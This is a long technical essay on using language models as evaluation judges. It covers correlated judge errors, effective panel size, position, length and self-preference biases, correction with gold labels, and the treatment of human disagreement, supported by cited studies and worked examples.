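Each judge's error on an output behaves like the sum of a part that all the judges share and a part of the judge's own. Averaging more judgements shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the average falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$ rather than zero. If the standard deviation of each error (σ) is 1 point and the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.4, nine judgements reduce the standard error from 1 point to 0.68, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.63. Nine independent judgements would reduce it to 0.33.

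The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. Setting $\sigma^2/m_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

| Judges (*m*) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
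| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

### Correlation from difficulty alone

Errors can be correlated even if the judgements of each output are independent. Suppose a judge is right about output *i* with probability $p_i$ on every call, whatever happened on earlier calls. Across the whole dataset, a correct first call suggests that the output is easy, so the next call is more likely to be correct too. The covariance between two calls is the variance of $p_i$, and each call has variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average accuracy. The correlation is therefore

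$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

In the earlier voting example, the judge was right 85% of the time on half the outputs and 40% on the rest. Its average accuracy is 62.5%, and its accuracy on each half is 22.5 points from that average, so ρ is $0.225^2/(0.625\times0.375)$, or about 0.22. The effective number of judges therefore cannot exceed about 4.6.

That number describes the precision of an average and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. If five independent judges were each right 62.5% of the time on every output, their majority would be right 72% of the time. In the example, the majority of five votes is right only 64.5% of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard half.

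### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main task, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and included equal numbers with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

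The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Kohli repeated the test on two other sets from ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers:

| Test | Effective judges | Panel's majority | Best single judge | If judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
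| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli used the gold labels to pick the best judge. An evaluator without labels might have picked a worse one.

Agreement between judges was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it looked. On the main test, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

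For the last column of the table, Kohli recorded how often each model confused one label with another at each of three levels of human disagreement. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently at those rates. On the main test, allowing for the three levels explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulated and real panels. Allowing for ten levels explained 13.5%.

However, human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. If nearly all people agree on an item but most models get it wrong, the simulation treats it as easy. The gap therefore doesn't show how much of the correlation comes from the models' shared flaws and how much from items that are hard for models. Either way, more votes from similar models would do little to close the gap.

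Kohli also tried to improve accuracy by weighting the same votes. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement without gold labels, lowered it to 70.7%. A third scheme, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

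Human labels seemed more independent. Ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent ones on the main test and between 4.0 and 4.8 on the other two ChaosNLI sets. But Kohli drew those labels at random from each item's pool of 100, without tracking who gave them. This makes the labels for each item independent, so the comparison leaves out any habits that a person would bring to many items. Kohli also scored the human labels against answers that those same labels helped determine.

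Using the majority label as the truth also makes some reasonable answers count as errors. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half the people had chosen it. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer models on the same three kinds of item. Scored against the majority label, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 judges. The panel's votes matched the full spread of human answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would, so crediting the models for minority answers helped only a little. If further models resembled the first 32, an unlimited panel would be worth between 2.4 and 4.0 human labels.

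### What changes between judgements

The correlation depends on where the extra judgements come from:

| Extra judgement | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | Random choices while generating the reply | The model's knowledge, habits and reading of the instructions |
| Same model, new prompt | The wording or the order of the options as well | The model's knowledge and habits |
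| Different model | The developer, the training and the typical severity | Probably much of the training data, and whatever misleads models in general |
| Same person, new output | The output | That person's severity and habits |

Repeating a prompt is the cheapest option and changes the least. Yagubyan found that the gains from asking the same judge again level off after about 20 calls, and the extra calls only help identify that judge's usual verdict. A more consistent judge can also be worse. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores correlated less with human ratings (0.03 compared with 0.51 on mathematics).

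*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) measured the correlation between repeated calls to the same judge. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to randomly chosen visitors. Dooskin also tested a larger Gemini model and a different prompt. The correlation between one judge's votes on the same A/B test was between 0.34 and 0.51, which made 16 votes worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones.

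These figures compare votes, not errors, and votes would also be correlated if the judges agreed because they were right. But the judges mostly agreed on something other than the truth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the verdicts of the two models agreed at 0.74 and those from the two prompts at 0.88, while each judge's agreement with the real results was only about 0.2. Panels that drew half their votes from each model or prompt did no better than panels from a single source, within the margin of error. (Dooskin's company sells a product based on such predictions, and the paper declares the conflict of interest.)

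Changing the prompt had little effect in Kohli's study too. Rewording it or reversing the list of labels left the panel worth about 2.2 judges. When the models were asked to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Changing the model changes more verdicts than changing the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check 600 answers against an answer key, using different prompts and amounts of reasoning. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, a new prompt changed 17.5% of verdicts on average, and a new model changed 36.5%. But models that disagree more often don't necessarily make independent errors. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers, compared with 0.44 between models from the same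 developer. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hiring more people reduces the effect of one rater's severity, but it doesn't remove errors from beliefs they all share. Dooskin gave 50 of the web-page tests to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience. They agreed with one another fairly well but were right only 48.5% of the time, and the majority was right on 24 of the 50 tests. By the formula, the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

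### When a panel beats its best member

A panel can fail to beat its best member even when every judge contributes some independent information, because the weaker judges also add error. Suppose the best judge's errors have standard deviation σ and another judge's have *t*σ. The average of the two has variance $(1+t^2+2\rho t)\sigma^2/4$, which is lower than the best judge's own variance only if

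$$t<\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho$$

If two judges' errors are independent, an equal-weight average of their scores is more accurate than the better judge alone as long as the other judge's standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the better judge's. This limit falls to 1.38 when the errors have a correlation of 0.4, and to 1.11 at 0.8. Panels should therefore do best when their members are about equally good and make different errors.

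A panel of equally good judges can still be barely more accurate than a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The study attributes the tiny gain to errors that the top judges share. When judges debated, every combination scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below its strongest member.

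*GradeLegal* (2026) found much larger gains when it had models grade German law exams and measured their agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a rubric and a sample solution, a panel of three large open models scored 0.881 on public law, compared with 0.790 for its best member. A panel of three smaller models scored 0.488 on criminal law, compared with 0.336 for its best member. But these results come from only 16 public-law and 71 criminal-law scripts.

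The criminal-law gain also depended on how the panel combined its grades. Taking the lowest of the three grades gave 0.488, while taking the median gave only 0.365. Taking the lowest probably worked by offsetting generosity, since 34% of the resulting grades were still at least two points too high. With harsh judges, the same rule would make the grading worse. *GPBam* (2026), a later benchmark of German public law, cites *GradeLegal*'s gain of up to 0.15 to support its own three-judge panel. But *GPBam* takes the median, and the largest gain from the median with full grading materials was about 0.09, on the 16 public-law scripts.

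Panels can also reduce the effect of differences in severity while leaving other errors in place. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of toxicity and sentiment, the typical gap between the judges' mean score and the human mean shrank by 35% to 37%. Some models rated consistently high and others low, so part of their bias cancelled out. Adding a fourth or fifth judge helped only slightly. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because judges can differ in severity and still make mistakes on the same items.

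Some evidence for panels shows only that the judges disagree. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) concludes that its three judges "are not redundant", partly because the third often breaks a tie between the other two. A judge that answered at random would also break those ties, so gold labels are needed to test whether the third judge is right when the others disagree. Agreement between judges also needs to be checked against gold labels. In five or six of the seven panels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), depending on the setting, every pair of judges agreed with each other more closely than any judge agreed with the labels.

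### Why correlated judges stop too early

An adaptive rule that stops when the judges agree will stop sooner if the judges share errors. With independent judges who are right 70% of the time on every output, the earlier rule, which waits for a four-vote lead, takes 9.3 votes on average and is wrong 3.3% of the time.

Suppose the judges are still right 70% of the time overall, but are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the outputs and 10% of the time on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.57. The rule stops after only 5.0 votes on average and is wrong 25% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the votes would think the judges were unusually good, because they reach a clear verdict in about half the expected number of votes.

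In one of Dooskin's web-page tests, all 36 votes from two separate panels favoured an interactive sign-up flow, but the plain sign-up page had won the experiment by a statistically significant margin. The rule would have stopped after four votes, and the other 32 would not have changed the verdict. When two separate runs were both unanimous about a test, they gave the same verdict all 31 times. But on a fresh set of tests, Dooskin found that unanimous verdicts did no better than chance after adjusting for how often the new version of a page wins. That set had only 33 unanimous verdicts, too few to settle the question.

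Agreement among judges still helps identify the riskier verdicts. On Kohli's main test, accuracy was 90.9% when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't. But the evaluator has to measure those rates on labelled outputs instead of calculating them as if the votes were independent. An evaluator who wanted at most 5% of verdicts to be wrong couldn't achieve that with this panel, even by accepting only verdicts on which all nine judges agreed.

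### Choosing the next judge by what it adds

An accurate judge may add nothing to a panel that already includes a similar one. When Kohli removed one judge at a time, the panel became more accurate in six of the nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points. Choosing the best judge from each developer didn't help, since the seven judges were equivalent to only 1.93 independent ones.

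Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and allowed up to two replacements. In all eight tests, they found replacements that made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth for accuracy and added ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

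*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, by Zhu, Xie and Rao, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Label a small set of outputs and run all the candidate judges on them.
2. For each combination of verdicts from the judges chosen so far, use the average gold label as the predicted probability that the output is correct.
3. Calculate how much each remaining judge would reduce the squared error of these predictions on labelled outputs held back for checking.
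4. Add the judge with the largest reduction, after allowing for cost, and repeat until no judge reduces the error by more than a set amount, such as 0.005.
5. Repeat the search within groups of outputs that the evaluator can identify in advance, to find judges worth calling only for those groups.

For example, suppose half the outputs are correct and the first judge is right 80% of the time. The squared error is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Adding an exact copy of this judge leaves the error at 0.16. Adding a judge that is right only 65% of the time but makes independent errors reduces it to 0.150, which is enough to justify including that judge on the panel. The final verdict always follows the better judge, but the weaker judge's verdict helps show how far to trust it. The better judge has an 88% chance of being right when the two agree and a 68% chance when they disagree.

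The procedure was more accurate than both the best single judge and the full panel on four of seven tests:

| Test | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Judges called per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 of 7 |
| Reasoning in maths answers (GSM8K) | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 of 7 |
| Safety of replies (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 of 7 |
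| Computer code (MBPP) | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 of 7 |
| Choosing between answers (RewardBench) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 of 7 |
| Chatbot preferences (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 of 7 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 of 5 |

The full panel beat the best single judge on three tests and lost on four, so neither is a safe default. On Arena100K, the procedure stopped after one judge because no other judge added enough. A model trained to combine all the judges' judgements usually had a lower squared error than the procedure, but it required a judgement from every judge for every output.

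Because the procedure adds judges one at a time, it can miss two that are useful only together. It also needs enough labels to cover the possible combinations of verdicts, and seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a companion paper, compared a full table of combinations with simpler methods that give each judge a weight or reliability score. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons on real data, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The full table worked well on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts, but only once the labelled set included every combination in the test. Its error then fell from 0.224 to 0.061.

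## Judges that are wrong on average, and outputs with no single right grade

Even with independent judges, the average of *m* judgements misses an output's true quality by the bias *b* plus whatever random error remains. Squaring that miss and averaging it over many repetitions gives the mean squared error:

$$E\left[(\bar y-q)^2\right]=b^2+2b\,E[\bar e]+E[\bar e^{\,2}]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the *m* random errors. The middle term vanishes because random errors average zero. Only the last term depends on *m*.

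Suppose a judge's bias is 0.3 points and the variance of its judgements is 1. If we average *m* judgements, bias contributes 0.09 to the mean squared error and random error contributes 1/*m*. The two are about equal at 11 judgements, and bias is larger from 12 onwards.

| Judgements (*m*) | Typical total error | 95% margin | Intervals that contain the true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | ±1.96 | 94% |
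| 4 | 0.58 | ±0.98 | 91% |
| 11 | 0.43 | ±0.59 | 83% |
| 25 | 0.36 | ±0.39 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.32 | ±0.20 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.30 | ±0.10 | under 0.01% |

The evaluator calculates the margin from the spread of the judgements, which the bias does not affect. So as the evaluator collects more judgements, the interval shrinks around *q* + *b* and becomes more likely to exclude the right answer.

Grading more outputs narrows the margin of error around a system's average but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. A system that is right half the time would appear to be right 60% of the time, and the margin is only ±3 points with 1,000 outputs. Across 21 levels of true accuracy, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true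 value, except at a few levels around 75%, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

### How large the biases are

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 model judges the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, and the median across the judges was 4.5. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and the much older GPT-4o by 4.5.

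The evidence on length is harder to interpret. In the same study, Norman and colleagues found a negligible correlation, below 0.011 for every judge, between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. But they used one prompt and ordinary pairs of answers, in which the effects of length and quality are mixed together. Tests that deliberately change length do find an effect. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of text and images were more vulnerable to a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning than to a change of order. The direction of the effect also varies. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

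Judges' preference for their own outputs is the most disputed of the three. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

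Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies came from judges guessing. A model that answers a question wrongly often can't judge answers to it either, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer by chance. To separate the two effects, they replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked how often the judge voted for that. On one dataset, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across four earlier experiments they reproduced, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder could still be large, as with Gemma 2 9B, which kept 22.9 of its 43.5 points.

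This objection also partly applies to the doctors' questions. Comparing several judges on the same answer controls for how good the answer is, but not for how accurate each judge is. If stronger models both write better answers and rank them more accurately, a strong judge will put its own good answer nearer the top than noisier judges do, and a weak judge will put its own poor answer nearer the middle than more accurate judges do. Both would look like self-preference, so 1.22 places is probably an overestimate, though it is hard to say by how much.

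### Biases that a design can cancel

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 76% of the time when that answer comes first, but only 38% of the time when it comes second. If the evaluator always shows the better answer second, extra votes make the majority more likely to pick the worse one. If half the votes use each order, the better answer gets 57% of them on average, so extra votes help. Using both orders equally works whenever being first gives the same advantage to either answer, because the effects of order then cancel out.

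For a judge at temperature zero, two calls with the order swapped are therefore more informative than ten calls in one order. If the two verdicts conflict, the evaluator has a tie. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for this, and the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

Randomising the order once per pair takes fewer judgements. It stops position from favouring one system across a benchmark, but each verdict is still as biased as before.

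| Bias | What the evaluator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Judge both orders and average | Ties where the verdicts conflict |
| Own outputs | Never let a model grade itself | Any liking for similar models |
| Length | Compare answers of similar length | Cases where the longer answer is longer because it is more complete |
| Severity | Use the same judge for both systems | Severity that differs between the systems |
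| Errors that all available judges share | Nothing in the design | All of it |

Hiding model names does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model wrote each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Giving the judges a scoring rubric made no difference either. Swapping the order of the answers can't cancel a bias toward longer answers, since their lengths stay the same. For the last row, and whatever remains of the others, the evaluator needs a reference outside the judges.

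### Why repeats at temperature zero are reassuring and shouldn't be

Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges and also the best repeatability. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs at temperature zero was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. A judge can be both biased and repeatable, since one that always chose the first answer would score 1.

At temperature zero, σ is close to zero, so two calls give a very narrow interval around *q* + *b*. To find the bias, the evaluator has to change something that should not affect the verdict, such as presentation order, or compare the verdicts with gold labels. Norman and colleagues recommend checking for position bias whenever repeatability is above 0.95.

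### Correcting the average with gold labels

Suppose a model judge grades 1,000 outputs and passes 600 of them. Experts and the judge then both grade a further 200 outputs, chosen at random. The experts find 100 of the 200 correct. The judge passes 90 of the correct outputs and 30 of the 100 incorrect ones.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the gold labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it:

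1. On the 1,000 outputs without gold labels, the judge's pass rate is 60%.
2. On the 200 with gold labels, the judge's pass rate is 60% and the experts' is 50%, so the judge is 10 points too generous.
3. The corrected estimate is 60% − 10%, or 50%.

The alternative, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates:

1. On the gold labels, the judge passes a share *t* = 0.9 of correct outputs and a share *f* = 0.3 of incorrect ones.
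2. If a share θ of all outputs is correct, the judge should pass $p = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$ of them.
3. Solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.6-0.3}{0.9-0.3}=0.5$$

Both methods remove the bias, but their margins of error are very different. The table includes a tuned version, PPI++, which starts from the experts' pass rate on the gold sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's two pass rates. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's grades, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ here is about 0.52.

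| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 outputs | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Experts alone, 200 outputs | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate adjustment | 50% | ±10.3 |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 |

The only wrong estimate has the smallest margin. The error-rate adjustment does worse than ignoring the judge's verdicts, because dividing by *t* − *f* magnifies every sampling error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the error-rate adjustment in large samples, and that no standard estimator improves on well-tuned PPI++ for yes-or-no grades.

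Lee and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet before the error-rate adjustment can beat the gold labels alone. A judge that is equally good at spotting correct and incorrect outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited calls to it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

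They still prefer the adjustment, for a different reason. Gold samples are often old or chosen to contain many mistakes. Suppose only 25% of the gold sample is correct, but the judge's error rates are the same as before. The judge would overestimate the share correct in that sample by 20 points, so PPI would lower the 60% to 40%, while the error-rate adjustment would still give 50%.

That advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on every system, which isn't always the case. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a *t* − *f* of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for two such systems can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%, and the judge passes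 90% of correct answers from both, but 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. The judge then passes 62% of A's answers and 67.5% of B's. Dividing that 5.5-point gap by a shared *t* − *f* of 0.6 widens B's false lead to about 9 points. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data, where the interval for the difference lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, and recommends checking the error rates separately for each system before sharing them.

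Once an evaluator corrects for bias, more calls to the judge do little to reduce uncertainty. In the example, grading an unlimited number of outputs instead of 1,000 would reduce the PPI++ margin only from 5.7 points to 5.5. The remaining uncertainty comes from having just 200 gold labels. Repeating the judgements of each output helps only if the vote tracks the gold labels more closely than a single call does.

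### Why a judge can't replace most gold labels

How many gold labels a judge can save depends on the correlation *r* between its verdicts and the gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no grades no unbiased method can stretch the gold labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

however many outputs the judge grades. In the example, $r^2$ is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. A margin of ±5 points takes 384 gold labels without the judge and 240 with it.

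Their main theorem covers a judge that is no better than the model it grades, meaning that its verdicts match the gold labels no more often than the model's outputs are correct. For such a judge, $r^2$ is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2 and the judge can replace at most half of the gold labels.

For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdict is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect outputs. Out of 100 outputs, the judge marks as incorrect 9 of the 10 incorrect ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Half of its "incorrect" verdicts are therefore mistakes, and we need gold labels to identify which ones. The factor in this case is about 1.6.

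A high rate of agreement with the gold labels doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful. If 90% of the gold labels are passes, a judge that ignored the outputs and passed 90% of them at random would agree with the labels 82% of the time and have no bias, but it wouldn't reduce the number of gold labels needed. A judge weaker than the models it grades can even make better models look worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and every model being tested gets right whatever the judge gets right. The models then lose points only where they are right and the judge is wrong, so the ranking is reversed.

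In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded a far weaker model. The experiments used judges from 2024, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model it grades, so the limit stays the same if both improve. The limit should also apply to a majority vote of repeated judgements, as long as the vote is no more accurate than the graded model.

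This limit rises to 2/ε if the judge makes only a share ε of the mistakes that the model makes. A judge with a fifth of the model's errors could therefore, in principle, make a set of labels as useful as one ten times its size. Such a judge is plausible where checking is much easier than doing, where there is enough data to train a specialised judge, or where a strong model grades a cheap one.

### One expert judgement or many cheap ones

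Mallen and Belrose (2024) had already examined the choice between quality and quantity for training labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify text, using accurate labels at a notional $1 each and labels from a much weaker model at 10 cents each. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with $1,024 or more. Between those budgets, training on many cheap labels first and then on some accurate ones worked best.

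Those models are old now, and stronger ones needed fewer labels. With GPT-4o-mini, ten accurate examples were enough for 92% accuracy on one test, so the researchers never found a budget at which cheap labels were the better choice. Training also differs from grading, because a model that can already partly do a task can learn the right rule from labels that are often wrong, while averaging scores uses no prior knowledge that could correct the errors.

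Grading still follows the same broad pattern, for a simpler reason. Suppose the expert has no bias and a variance of 1, and the cheap judge has a bias of 0.3 and the same variance. One expert judgement of an output has a mean squared error of 1, while the average of two cheap ones has a lower error of 0.09 + 0.5, or 0.59. More cheap judgements can't bring the error below 0.09, but 12 expert judgements bring it down to 0.083. At the earlier prices of $5 per judgement for a person and one cent for a model, the cheap judge is better for any budget under $60 per output.

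Hardly anyone spends $60 on judging one output, so for a single grade, a mildly biased model called many times is usually better value than one expert. If the model's bias were 1 point instead of 0.3, it could not beat one expert judgement however many times it was called. For a system's average over hundreds of outputs, the random errors are small and bias makes up nearly all of the error. This favours spending on experts, or on combining expert and model judgements through PPI++.

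### When more raters measure a split instead of removing it

All of this assumes that each output has a true grade. The human labels in ChaosNLI, the dataset used in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cast doubt on that assumption. On some items all 100 people agreed, and on others they split almost evenly among the three labels.

Some careful readers will say that "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "The man is a musician", and others will say that the first sentence only makes the second likely, because they read "implies" differently. Suppose 60% of people say yes. Ten raters would estimate that share to within about 30 percentage points, 100 to within about 10, and 1,000 to within about 3. Adding raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement among them.

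Differences in values can cause disagreements that are just as stable. When comparing two replies to a political question, one person may care most about bluntness and another about courtesy, and each would give the same verdict if asked again next week.

An evaluator can distinguish random error from differences in values or interpretation by asking the same people again after a delay. Random error will make them contradict themselves, whereas a difference in values or interpretation will mostly make them repeat their answers. The formula for the standard error doesn't separate the two, since σ includes both. Homan and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters disagree more often because of perspective or ambiguity than because of noise.

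### Majority, average or whole distribution

When people differ for good reason, the evaluator has to decide what the final grade should represent. Suppose everyone gives answer A a 3 out of 5, while 60% of people give answer B a 2 and 40% give it a 5. A wins by 3 to 2 if the evaluator uses the most common grade, but B wins by 3.2 to 3.0 if the evaluator uses the average. Nobody has made a mistake, and more judgements would not settle which answer is better.

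The sample size depends on this choice too. For answer B:

| Target | Result | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common grade | 2 | About 65 for a 95% chance of finding it |
| Average | 3.2 | About 33 for a margin of ±0.5 |
| Whole distribution | 60% give 2, 40% give 5 | About 92 for a margin of ±10 points on each share |

Finding the majority opinion reliably takes many raters when opinion is close. If 52% of people would say yes and 48% no, the majority of a 101-person panel will say yes only about two thirds of the time, and raising that to 95% takes roughly 1,700 raters. That many raters are probably not worth paying for, because a reader learns almost nothing about what people think of the output from a label that rests on a 52–48 split.

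The target also determines what counts as bias. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict has no error when the target is the majority verdict, but it misrepresents the distribution of verdicts. Gold-label correction depends on the same choice, because it moves the estimate towards whatever the gold labels record.

### Disagreement as error, and as information

There are good reasons to treat disagreement as error. Many questions have one right answer, such as whether a program runs or whether a source contains a quotation, and people who get them wrong are not paying attention or lack some knowledge. Vague instructions also cause disagreement that is not worth preserving. Some decisions need a single label even when people disagree, such as whether a filter should block a reply. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their differences. Without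 such an assumption, the formulas above have nothing to estimate.

On this view, *m* should be small. The evaluator collects two or three judgements per output, stops if they agree, and sends the output to an expert if they don't. If raters keep disagreeing, rewriting the instructions will probably help more than adding a tenth rater.

The argument for treating disagreement between judges as information is that a majority label makes a 51–49 item look the same as a 99–1 item. If a minority group regularly sees things differently, majority labels also discard its view every time. Homan and colleagues take this position on subjective ratings, where in their words "the ground truth is a distribution". A model that gives the minority's answer on such an item isn't wrong in the same way as one that makes an arithmetic mistake, and scoring both as errors hides the difference.

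An evaluator who accepts this needs dozens of raters for each contested output. They shouldn't stop at a four-vote lead, because they would then declare a winner even when people are evenly divided. Adaptive sampling can still help if the evaluator collects a few judgements of every output and many more only where the first few differ.

This argument is strongest for safety, offence and taste, and weak for factual accuracy. Most benchmarks contain some of each, so a single policy for the whole dataset is likely to be wrong for part of it. A sensible default is to treat disagreement as error if an expert can point to the mistake, and otherwise as information about how opinions differ.

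Repeated calls to one model can't replace those raters, because they measure how much that model's own answers vary. A large number of similar people can't replace them either. If 80% of one group and 30% of an equally large second group would approve of a reply, approval across both groups is 55%. A panel drawn only from the first group will converge on 80% as it grows, and with 1,000 raters its margin of error will be about 2.5 points.
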